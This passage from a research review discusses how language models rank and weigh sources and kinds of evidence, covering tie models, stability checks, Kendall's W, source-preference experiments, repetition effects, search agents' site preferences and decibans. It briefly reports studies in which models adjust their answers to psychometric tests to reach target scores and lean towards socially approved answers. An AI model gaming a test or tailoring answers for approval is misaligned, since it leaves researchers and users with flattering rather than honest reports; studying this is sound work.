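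In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a tie occurs when the perceived difference between two items is smaller than some threshold. The Davidson model of 1970 gives each item a strength *w* = e^*s* and makes wins, losses and ties occur in the ratio

> *wᵢ* : *wⱼ* : ν√(*wᵢwⱼ*)

where a larger ν means more ties. If ν is 1, two types with equal scores tie a third of the time, while the trial and the story in the table would tie 21% of the time. Davidson's model also keeps the odds of winning rather than losing the same however common ties are. The Rao–Kupper model does not, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains.

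If every pair comes up equally often, Davidson's model ranks items in the same order as giving two points for a win and one for a tie, so the half-win method is enough if a researcher wants only the order. Both extensions assume that ties are most common between items with similar scores. Ameli and colleagues found that this assumption fit people's votes on chatbots poorly. With one tie setting for all pairs, the errors in predicting ties exceeded 10%, and letting the setting vary between pairs cut them by a factor of about 100. The assumption could also fail for evidence types if a model calls trials and personal stories tied because they answer different questions.

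### Checking that the ranking is stable

The first check is to swap the options. Belem and colleagues asked every question in both orders. If both answers favored the same option but differed in strength, they kept the milder one. If the answers favored different options, they counted the pair as a tie. This is reasonable for scoring, but it hides position bias unless the researcher reports the reversals separately.

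Rewording can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated a source that was "K years old" differently from one "established in year Y". GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but in only 53% when it was identified by its handle on X. But in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found that three models' accuracy changed little whether they were asked to rate a news outlet or give their opinion of it, and whether they were asked in English or German.

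They also repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. On average, 98% of Mixtral's answers matched its most common answer to the same prompt, compared with 95% for Llama 3.3 and 87% for GPT-oss.

Repeating a prompt does not show whether a ranking holds when the example changes. In Lee's benchmark, models repeated 92% to 99% of their choices when they received the same scenarios three to four weeks later. But when they wrote five different stories for the same conditions, all five choices agreed only 57% to 69% of the time. This can still reflect a fairly consistent preference, because a model that makes its usual choice 90% of the time would make five matching choices in 59% of cases, compared with 6% for choosing at random between two options.

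To check for cycles, the researcher takes every set of three types and looks at the three choices between them. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports this check on two older models that compared chatbots' answers to the same instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's choices were inconsistent in 4% to 8% of cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 21% to 23%, depending on which chatbots were compared. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely did better than chance, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles and random choices would therefore produce them in 25% of cases. GPT-4 Turbo's cycles were most common when all three chatbots were about equally good, and they disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all the instructions. A researcher should therefore look for cycles on each topic as well as in the totals.

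Kendall's W measures how closely several models agree on an order. The researcher adds up the ranks that each evidence type receives. These totals are as far apart as possible when the models agree completely, and equal when their orders cancel out. W is the sum of the totals' squared distances from their average, divided by the largest possible value of that sum, which is *m*²(*n*³ − *n*)/12 for *m* models ranking *n* types without ties.

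Suppose two models rank four types of evidence in the order review, trial, cohort study, story, and a third model swaps the first two. The rank totals are 4, 5, 9 and 12, with an average of 7.5. The squared distances from that average add up to 41 out of a possible 45, so Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, is 0.91. Models that learned from the same text can share mistakes, so a high W does not mean the order is right.

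### What models answer about real news outlets

Researchers have asked models about news outlets far more often than about evidence types. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 outlets and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model did not know the site. For outlets that every model rated, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.79, equivalent to a Kendall's W of about 0.81. The models' average correlation with human experts was only 0.50.

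Larger models from the same company more often answered that they did not know an outlet, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has a similar address. A model can also be right by luck. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama rated gooddaytemple.com low because it had no information that the site was reputable. Experts also rated the site low, but the same reasoning would lead Llama to give any good new outlet a low rating.

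Wenzel Neves and colleagues found much closer agreement between models and experts, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. These outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, so the models had probably learned more about them. The models may also have learned the experts' ratings. GPT-oss's explanations of its ratings mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check, the site that supplied the expert ratings, 88 times. Loru and colleagues found that models could rate outlets with little more than the name. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.86 with an outlet's homepage and 0.78 with only its address.

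Seven of Yang and Menczer's nine models showed a liberal slant, rating left-leaning outlets more generously than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts. Loru and colleagues found that models were more likely to call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that their models' credibility ratings of American outlets were closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans', but they suggest the models may simply have followed the experts, whose ratings were also closer to Democrats'. Following the experts cannot explain the other two results, which measure how far the models depart from expert ratings, though the experts could have a slant of their own.

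### Why the textbook answer is weak evidence

A model that ranks systematic reviews first and expert opinion last may only be repeating what it has read. This hierarchy appears in textbooks, on library websites and in papers about language models. For example, Polzak and colleagues included a version of the Oxford levels in one of their prompts, and *Med-R²* lists the order in an appendix. A model can learn the order without learning to weigh one study against another.

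Psychologists' questionnaires have the same problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used ones. The models could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

Models also tend to give answers that people approve of, which in human surveys is called social desirability bias. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found this bias in models from several companies. On a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, their answers leaned towards the more admired end of each trait, such as agreeable rather than hostile. The bias was stronger in larger and newer models, and it grew when the models were told that the questions were a personality survey. Paraphrasing the questions did not remove it. A model asked to rank kinds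 of evidence may likewise say it trusts randomized trials more than anecdotes because people admire that answer, and rewording the question may not prevent this.

One remedy is to make both options equally respectable. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does this for personality tests by pairing statements that describe different traits but that raters found about equally desirable. For evidence, a researcher could use a pair like the flawed trial and the careful cohort study, where GRADE reverses the usual order and ranks the cohort study higher. Repeating the usual order would then give the wrong answer, so the model has to apply what it knows about study quality. This still tests only what the model states, which may be less than it has learned. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that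 researchers can recover the strength of evidence from models' internal activations but not from the grades the models state.

A stated ranking is more informative when it departs from the textbook hierarchy, because the model is less likely to have copied its answer. If a model repeatedly ranks lived experience above controlled trials on whether a drug works, with the options in both orders and the question in several wordings, memorizing the hierarchy cannot explain the result.

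## Letting the model choose between conflicting sources

A researcher can find a model's revealed ranking of sources by giving it conflicting documents from each pair of sources and noting which document its answer agrees with. The answer also depends on factors such as each document's position in the prompt and how likely its claim sounds. Schuster and colleagues found a simple way to subtract these effects. They compared sources, but the method would also work for types of evidence.

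### Plausible facts and invented sources

Schuster and colleagues took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one fact at a time. They moved numbers by up to 20% and exact dates by up to a year, and had a language model write alternatives for facts such as a person's profession. One of them checked every alternative by hand. This produced 7,440 pairs of descriptions, each pair differing in a single fact. In one pair, a small business owner called Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one description and on 14 August 1987 in the other.

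The researchers then invented sources of four kinds: government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (the Melvidra News Press), social media users (@GrantedMortal7505) and private individuals (Matthew Chen). Each prompt shows the two descriptions as tables, so that neither has a more persuasive style, with a source named above each. The prompt ends with a question about the disputed fact, with the two versions as answers A and B. Instead of letting the model write a reply, they measured the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B".

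They did this in both orders with 13 open-weight models from four families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. When the prompt named no sources, the models chose the altered fact 49% to 54% of the time, so neither version was much more plausible than the other. At least 98% of the time, the models could also tell what kind of source each invented name belonged to.

### The source preference metric

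For each pair, the researchers ask the question once without sources and once with them, and subtract:

> source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

They first rescale the probabilities so that A and B add up to 1. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.57, "B" 0.38 and everything else 0.05, the rescaled probability of A is 0.57/0.95, or 0.60. A positive result means that naming the sources moved the model towards the answer from A's source.

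Here is a worked case with invented numbers. The civil registry gives the 1986 date and a social media user gives the 1987 date. The table shows the probability of the registry's date:

| | Registry's table first | Registry's table second |
|---|---|---|
| No sources named | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Sources named | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Source preference | +0.12 | +0.14 |

The average is +0.13, or 13 percentage points in favour of the registry. This model leans towards whichever table comes first. The figure was 0.38 without the sources and 0.52 with them, so the 0.52 alone could wrongly suggest that the source has little effect.

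The subtraction does not remove position bias completely. A strong bias can still make a real preference look smaller than it is, as it can when averaging over both orders. Schuster and colleagues found that models with more position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), so they treat their estimates as conservative. Measuring the change in log-odds would avoid this problem.

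Because the metric compares two sources at once, a 13-point preference could come from trust in the registry or distrust of the social media user. To separate these, the researchers also tested each kind of source against a table headed "No source available".

### The order the models followed

All 13 models favoured a fact with any kind of source over a fact without one. When both facts had sources, every model's preferences were transitive, meaning that they fitted a single ranking without cycles. Four kinds of source make six pairings with 64 possible sets of outcomes, of which only 24 have no cycles. A model that picked the winner of each pairing at random would therefore appear transitive 37.5% of the time, so one transitive model would be weak evidence of a real ranking, but 13 out of 13 is strong evidence.

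The models' rankings also largely agreed, with a Kendall's W of 0.74. Eleven of the 13 models ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues combined the 13 rankings with a voting method that treats each one as a ballot. In the combined ranking, governments came first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users tied for last.

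This overall order survived several changes to the prompt. Of the 13 models, 12 kept exactly the same ranking when the answers were "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B", and 10 did when the instruction was reworded. Only 8 kept the same ranking when the researchers removed every mention of sources except the names above the tables, although the overall order still didn't change. Individual models' rankings are therefore less stable than the overall one.

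Governments' lead over newspapers may partly reflect relevance. The researchers matched each agency to the kind of entity in question, so they attributed facts about people to a civil registry, while the newspapers were general ones. A civil registry is a better source than a local paper for a date of birth, but less obviously so for eye colour, which was also among the facts.

### Circulation, followers, age, gender and title

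The same method works for comparing sources of the same kind. Schuster and colleagues gave each newspaper a circulation of either 100 to 5,000 or 25,000 to 600,000, and each social media user either under 100 followers or at least 1,000. All 13 models favoured the more popular source. To check that the models were not just reacting to a large number, the researchers presented the same figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

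Personal characteristics mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured people with an academic title over people without one, women over men, and older people over younger ones, with people aged 18 to 25 favoured least. The gender preference is the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues report from studies of human readers, who found men more credible. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the entity, which is sensible if local reporters know more about local people.

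In another comparison, the two sources were "User" and "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to side with the assistant and larger ones with the user, except in the Gemma family, where every model sided with the user.

### Letting the model decline

When two unsourced tables disagree about an invented person, nobody can know the answer. A forced choice makes the model pick one anyway, so its preference might result from the question format. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered".

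Seven of the 13 models gave the option not to answer a probability below 4%, with or without sources. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave it the highest probability, 59% without sources and 46% with them. In the 14-billion version, the probability rose from 46% without sources to 56% with them. Among the answers that did choose a side, the preferences were still transitive in every model, and 11 of the 13 models gave the same ranking as before. The order of sources therefore does not depend on forcing a choice. The test also shows that most of these models will state a date of birth they have no way of knowing.

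### Comparing the choices with what the models say

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without showing them tables or a disputed fact. They worded the question 20 ways and presented the sources in both orders. They tested 15 contrasts between sources on 13 models, which gave 195 comparisons between a stated and a revealed preference.

In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the revealed one and significantly stronger. This is not very surprising, because a direct question contains only the two names, while a conflict also contains two tables and two answers that can influence the model. The researchers also measured stated preferences as a distance from 50% and revealed ones as a change from the unsourced answer, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

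In 38 cases, about one in five, a model had a significant preference in one direction when choosing and in the other when asked. This often happened where the model's choices were unusual. For instance, only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people over old ones in their choices, but both favoured old people when asked. The models also agreed more in their stated preferences (Kendall's W of 0.77) than in their choices (0.59), so a researcher who only asked them would have overestimated how similar their choices were.

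### How one user overturned the order

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether the order would hold when the less credible side had more support. They gave one version of a fact to a government agency and the other to social media, and added support for the social media version in three ways. The last column of the table shows how far this moved the source preference, averaged over the models:

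| Support for the social media version | Which side the models favoured | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | Social media | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | Government | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | Social media | 30.0 |

When two users' names each appeared above a copy of the same table, all 13 models sided with social media over the government. When both names appeared above a single copy, the models sided with the government, even though the majority was just as large. When one user's table appeared twice, every model sided with that user, even though there was no majority. This suggests that the models responded to the repeated table rather than the number of users. A second user could be a good reason to trust the table, since two people are less likely than one to make the same mistake.

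The preference therefore depended mainly on repetition of the text, and little on how many people were behind it. Showing the table again moved the preference by about 30 points, while adding a second user moved it by only about 4 to 6. Someone who says the same thing twice has given no new evidence, so no sensible rule for weighing sources would produce this result. Schuster and colleagues describe it as a preference for repeated tokens. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues split one text into four records, the layout changed the answer although the evidence was the same.

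Most models favoured an unsourced table shown twice over a sourced table shown once, reversing their earlier preference. Repetition had a larger effect when neither table had a source, so the source still had some influence, but repetition usually outweighed it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found a similar weakness in two locally run models, which counted copies of a report even after a note explained that they all came from one wire story, though Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note.

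### What prompting and training repaired

The simplest way to counter the effect of repetition is to tell the model to ignore it. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to work out which sources support each answer, judge their credibility, and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect in all four model families, but only the largest Llama model reliably went back to favoring the government source.

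They then trained the problem out of one of their smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Training reduced this quantity:

> 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher gets the prompt without repetition in both terms. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the original ones. The second makes the student's answers to prompts with a repeated table match the teacher's answers to the same prompts without the repetition. The training prompts used only 12 of the entities, and only newspapers and private individuals as sources. The researchers tested the student on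 the other 361 entities, with governments and social media users as sources.

The training worked well when combined with a prompt to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government and an unsourced table, repetition shifted the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the student's by 9.6. The student kept 21.5 points of the original 29.6-point preference for the government. In conflicts between governments and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The preference for governments rose from 3.4 points to 9.1, so the training and prompt slightly changed how strongly the model ranked one source above the other.

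In this model, the highest- and lowest-ranked kinds of source differed by only 3.4 points, and repeating a single table had an effect about ten times as large.

Treating two tables like one is correct only if the second table adds nothing. After training, the student distinguished less between two users with separate tables and two users sharing one. This is an improvement if the users with separate tables copied each other, but may be a loss if they did not. The model has to work out from the documents whether reports are independent. Schuster and colleagues also concede that in their simple setting, software could delete the duplicates. This is harder with real documents because they rarely match word for word.

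### Real outlets and real articles

Invented sources show how a model treats newspapers in general, but people use models with real newspapers. Khan and colleagues tested 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and shopping sites. They asked each model for rankings, and also gave it two stories with the same content but different outlet names and asked which better met journalistic standards. They did the same with paraphrased research papers and with identical products. Because they balanced the order and the content, a model that consistently picked one outlet's story must have been responding to the name.

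The standard deviation of the sources' win rates measures how strong a model's preferences are. If a model always followed one ranking, the win rates would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, giving a standard deviation of about 29 points. If it had no preferences, every source would win half the time and the standard deviation would be 0. When GPT-4.1 Mini was asked to compare American news outlets directly, the standard deviation was 29.0, so its stated preferences almost always followed one ranking. When it chose between stories, the figure was 18.1. The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B on shopping sites, with 16.6 when it was asked to compare the sites directly and 1.4 when it chose products.

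Preferences among shops, like those among journals, depended on the subject. Best Buy won 97% of comparisons when the product was electronics and 51% when it was groceries, which is how a well-informed shopper might choose.

Khan and colleagues tested whether a source could outweigh real differences in content. They collected articles on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows coverage from the left, centre and right side by side, and had models choose the best of three articles for each event. Hiding the outlets' names or swapping them between articles changed the choices substantially, and models chose right-leaning articles more often under a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Part of the models' apparent political slant was therefore a preference for certain outlets rather than for what the articles said. Smaller models showed much less of this preference and chose more evenly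 between the three sides.

An outlet's record is a reasonable guide to whether its news articles are true, since a reader cannot check most of what they report. But Khan and colleagues had asked for an article that was well written, informative and unbiased, and a reader can judge much of that from the text. They also told the models to set aside preconceived notions about outlets and judge only the article. This made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

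Instructions worked better when they told a model what to look for than when they told it to ignore a name. In a separate test, models chose between Amazon sellers offering the same product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to put price first. A model can act directly on an instruction to favour something visible in the prompt, but to ignore a name it has to work out what it would have chosen without the name.

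### Agents that search for themselves

In all these tests, the researchers chose the documents. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied twelve agents, models that take actions such as searching the web. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each agent wrote its own search query, received up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address, and selected which ones to show the user.

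Real search results differ in quality, so a site might win often because it has better items. Song and colleagues removed all site names and had another language model check which of the user's requirements each item met. They then compared only items from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. To control for position bias, they ran every rotation of each list of results, so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared two items only when they had appeared in the same position. They used the Bradley–Terry model, with Davidson's treatment of ties, to turn these comparisons into a score for each site. A score of +10 means the agent selects the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

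Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. For the four most common sites in each of the three fields, 110 of the 144 agent-site pairs showed a significant preference for or against a site, with medians of +15 points for favoured sites and −18 for avoided ones. The agents mostly agreed on which sites they preferred. All 12 favoured Walmart, though only two favoured Target, and ten favoured Booking.com while half avoided Expedia. Newer models in the Qwen and Llama families had stronger preferences than older ones, so these preferences do not seem to be fading.

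Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement more than the other. For example, one hotel might have a pool and free parking, and the other only a pool. They counted the cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two:

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | How often the agent chose the worse item (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
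| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

When the source gave agents no reason to prefer either item, they chose the worse one about a fifth of the time. This rose to about two thirds when the better item came from a source they avoided and the worse item from one they favoured. An avoided source lowered an item's chance of being chosen more than a favoured source raised it.

These figures could still reflect something in the items that the checking model missed. Its judgments agreed with those of human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but it saw only a title and an extract. So Song and colleagues changed the source information directly. Hiding every site name and address weakened the preferences. Restoring the names and addresses raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9, and in most agents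 the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

They also swapped only the sources between pairs of equally good items. In every field, every agent chose the same text more often when it appeared under a favoured site's name. The increase ranged from 19 to 65 points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though a few of the hotel differences were too small to be statistically reliable. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the name itself affects the choice.

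One explanation is that models learn the preference from accurate feedback. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products from made-up shops. If one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. If it had the better product half the time, they showed no preference. Nobody had rewarded the models for trusting the shop, but they learned that its name usually predicted the right answer and kept using it when the products were equally good. A model could learn to favour randomized trials in the same way, without learning to check whether a particular trial was any good.

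Agents also seem to use the shop's name to fill in missing information. When a user set a maximum price and the results did not show prices, agents sometimes reasoned that a favoured shop is usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference for the favoured shop by 3 to 28 points across all five models tested. Telling the agent that a shop's web address is unrelated to its prices had almost no effect. Telling it that the other shop is usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, though this replaces one assumption with another.

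### How far these results reach

Schuster and colleagues made the two facts in each conflict equally plausible, so even a slight preference for a source can settle the answer. When a model already has an answer, the source may matter much less. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what one of 132 real news sites had supposedly said. The size of the change in a model's answer was barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or its popularity (0.07), though popularity again counted for more than it should.

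Schuster and colleagues' study is also limited because it recorded the models' answers without letting them reason first. Reasoning might help a model detect that two tables are copies, or that a username is a poor authority on a birth date. The evidence so far suggests, however, that reasoning does not remove source preferences. Song and colleagues' agents wrote out their reasoning before every action and still had strong preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a prompt to think step by step helped models respond to whether a claim was accurate, but the improvement they report in sensitivity to reliable sources came from other prompts. Asking models to rate the source first raised the correlation with reliability to only 0.09, so being able to identify a reliable source evidently does not ensure that a model is influenced by it.

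All the prompts in Schuster and colleagues' experiment were in English, with American names and newspaper titles. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when two documents in different languages disagree, models consistently favour some languages over others. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, studied Turkish's two past-tense endings, a distinction English lacks. Native speakers in their experiment used one ending relatively more often for information from a trusted source and the other for information from a doubtful one. Ten language models made this distinction unreliably and often reversed it. The result is a reason not to assume that a ranking of sources measured in English holds in other languages, although choosing a verb ending is not the same as believing a claim.

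These experiments varied who made the claim but kept the kind of support the same or left it out, so their ranking of sources can't be converted into a ranking of evidence types. This is their most important limitation for ranking evidence. Choosing a hotel or an article is also not quite the same as accepting a claim.

The metric carries over easily. In the items on Quenavil and Dorsenil, a researcher would first present the two conclusions without the evidence for either, then add the trial and the cohort study, and take the difference between the two results. A description of a trial is longer than a source name, so the version without evidence would need a filler sentence of the same length, such as one on the colour and size of the tablets. Otherwise, the difference could include the effect of extra text.

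## Measuring how far each kind of evidence moves the model

A ranking can put trials above personal stories without showing how many stories would outweigh one trial. The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores describe only how often one kind of evidence wins. If trials are slightly but consistently more persuasive than cohort studies, a model could side with the trial in 95 of 100 conflicts. To measure how far one piece of evidence moves the model, a researcher asks it how probable a claim is, shows it the evidence, and asks again.

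### Decibans

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the migraine tablet works. It answers 0.60 after reading about a trial, or 0.35 after reading a patient's story instead. The trial raises the probability by 30 percentage points and the story by 5, but how much a rise means depends on where it starts. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the remaining doubt, while a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 reduces it by only about 7%. Adding 5 points for each of twenty stories would also take the probability past 1.

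Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the weight of evidence is the change in their logarithm:

> weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after ÷ odds before)

The factor of 10 gives the answer in decibans, a unit that Alan Turing and his colleagues used in wartime codebreaking. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

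| Evidence | Probability before | Probability after | Odds before | Odds after | Weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 5.4 |
| Patient's story | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.0 |

The trial multiplies the odds by 3.5. For a reader who follows the rules of probability, this means the trial's result was 3.5 times as likely when the tablet works as when it does not. The trial has about 5.5 times the weight of the story. Five stories of the same weight would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.57, and six to 0.63.

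### When a trial is worth five or six stories

That calculation assumes that every further story carries as much weight as the first, which is rarely true of patients' stories because one flaw can affect all of them. Suppose a reader thinks a forum is equally likely to publish every patient's story or only the successes. If it publishes everything, a story has an 80% chance of reporting success if the tablet works and a 50% chance if it does not. The first success story is then worth 0.8 decibans. Three in a row are worth 1.3 decibans together, but six are worth only 0.9, because an unbroken run of successes suggests that the forum leaves out the failures. No number of stories from this forum could match the trial, so a model would be wrong to keep adding 1.0 deciban for each one.

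A researcher should therefore show the model six stories together instead of multiplying the weight of one. The weights also have to stay the same when the starting probability or the order of the evidence changes. For example, a trial worth 5.4 decibans should raise the model's probability from 0.90 to 0.97.

Rounding can also make the comparison unreliable. If a model answers only in steps of 0.05, a move from 0.30 to 0.35 could reflect a change of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 2 decibans. The trial could then move the model about three times as far as a story does, or many times further. Averaging over many topics and repeated answers narrows this range.

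### EDB-Bio

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured weights of evidence using real biological data. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. A third are about whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, a third about whether cancer cells depend on a gene, and a third about whether a genetic variant shifts a trait in a given direction. A real experiment or study settles each hypothesis, but the model does not see that result. Instead, it reads up to 16 results from other studies and outputs the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

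Biologists ranked the evidence by relevance. For the drug hypotheses, all but the summary are measurements of the gene in question, and the order is:

1. the same drug in another cell line;
2. a drug that works by the same mechanism;
3. a different drug in the same cell line;
4. a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome in that cell line;
5. an unrelated drug and cell line.

This is not a ranking of evidence types such as trials and anecdotes. It is closer to what GRADE calls indirectness.

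Igoe and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the hypothesis is true, 0 if it is false). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.288, both worse than always answering 0.5. The models could still distinguish true hypotheses from false ones to some extent. Given one of each, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%.

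The models' main problem was that their probabilities were too low. This may be partly reasonable, because only about 9% of the drug measurements in the original data show a significant effect, and a model that did not know the benchmark was balanced had reason to start low. Instructing models to start from 0.5 made their probabilities somewhat more accurate, but the models became worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. The weight of evidence avoids the problem of a low starting point because it measures the change from the model's starting probability.

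### What training on a scoring rule changed

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. If that probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Igoe and colleagues used the Brier score as the reward to train two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, one to answer at once and the other to reason first. They also trained a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text, with a different proper scoring rule.

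All three versions beat 0.25 in every field. The classifier made the best forecasts, but the versions that answered in text were better calibrated, meaning that the hypotheses they rated at 0.7 came closer to being true 70% of the time.

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether the models' changes in belief were the right size. If a model raises its estimates for some hypotheses by 5 decibans, those hypotheses should turn out to be true with odds 5 decibans higher than comparable ones whose estimates barely changed. The researchers sorted each model's updates by size, compared only updates that began from similar probabilities, and fitted a line to the results. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means the model overreacts.

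Every model's slope was below 1. The original Qwen3, answering immediately, had a slope of 0.13, so when it updated by 8 decibans, only about 1 deciban was justified. Training raised its slope to 0.89, statistically compatible with 1. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were between these two values. A model can therefore state probabilities that are too low on average and still move them too far in response to new evidence.

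Part of this apparent overreaction is noise. The text-writing models answered once at each step, and their answers vary by chance, so some of the measured updates were unrelated to the evidence, which pulls the slope towards 0. The classifier gives the same answer every time, so noise cannot explain its slope of 0.41.

### Order, combination and relevance

Igoe and colleagues tested for order effects by putting the same persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results. They also tested whether weights add, meaning that two results shown together move the model by the sum of their separate weights. For this test, they reversed the effect of a supporting result to make an equal and opposite one, and showed the model each alone and then both together.

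| Model | Brier score | Extra weight of a result that comes first (decibans) | Departure from adding (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.297 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Trained Qwen3, answering at once | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Trained Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.207 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
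| Trained classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order effects are small compared with the 5.4-deciban effect of the invented trial, but the largest is about the size of the effect of the patient's story. Departures from additivity matter more. The original Qwen3's response to two results together could differ by 7.5 decibans from the sum of its responses to each, so saying "a trial is worth five stories" would mean very little for that model. GPT-5.6-Sol's responses come close to adding, although its forecasts were worse than a constant 0.5. The classifier made the best forecasts, but its responses added poorly, so a good forecasting score does not show that a model combines evidence consistently.

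A difference from the sum is not always an error, because someone who sees two similar experiments give opposite results may reasonably doubt both. The test also used one supporting and one opposing result, so it does not show whether the effects of six similar results would add up.

On average, every model moved up after supporting results, down after opposing ones and only a little after inconclusive ones. The models were worse at distinguishing degrees of relevance. On the drug hypotheses, all of them gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism, compared with the biologists' ranking. All except the trained versions gave too much weight to the genome-wide summary, which provides little information about the particular gene. On the genetic hypotheses, every model gave too much weight to the same variant's links with other traits, whereas the biologists ranked another variant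 in the same gene, linked to the same trait, highest. The models came closest to the biologists' ranking on the question of which genes cancer cells depend on.

Among the trained versions, the one that answered immediately followed the biologists' ranking most closely, but the correlation between relevance and the size of its updates was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the field. The correlation shouldn't be perfect, because a highly relevant experiment with an unclear result may justify only a small update. In the drug data, 88% of the results were inconclusive. Igoe and colleagues also acknowledge that the biologists' ranking could be wrong in places.

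The benefits of training carried over only partly to new fields. Classifiers trained on two fields and tested on the third kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. In each field, half of the hypotheses are true, so the classifiers may have carried over little more than a good starting probability.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

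A weight in decibans measures how far evidence moved a model but not how easily later evidence would move it back. Two models could both reach 0.60 after reading the trial. A contrary cohort study might then lower one to 0.35 and leave the other at 0.58.

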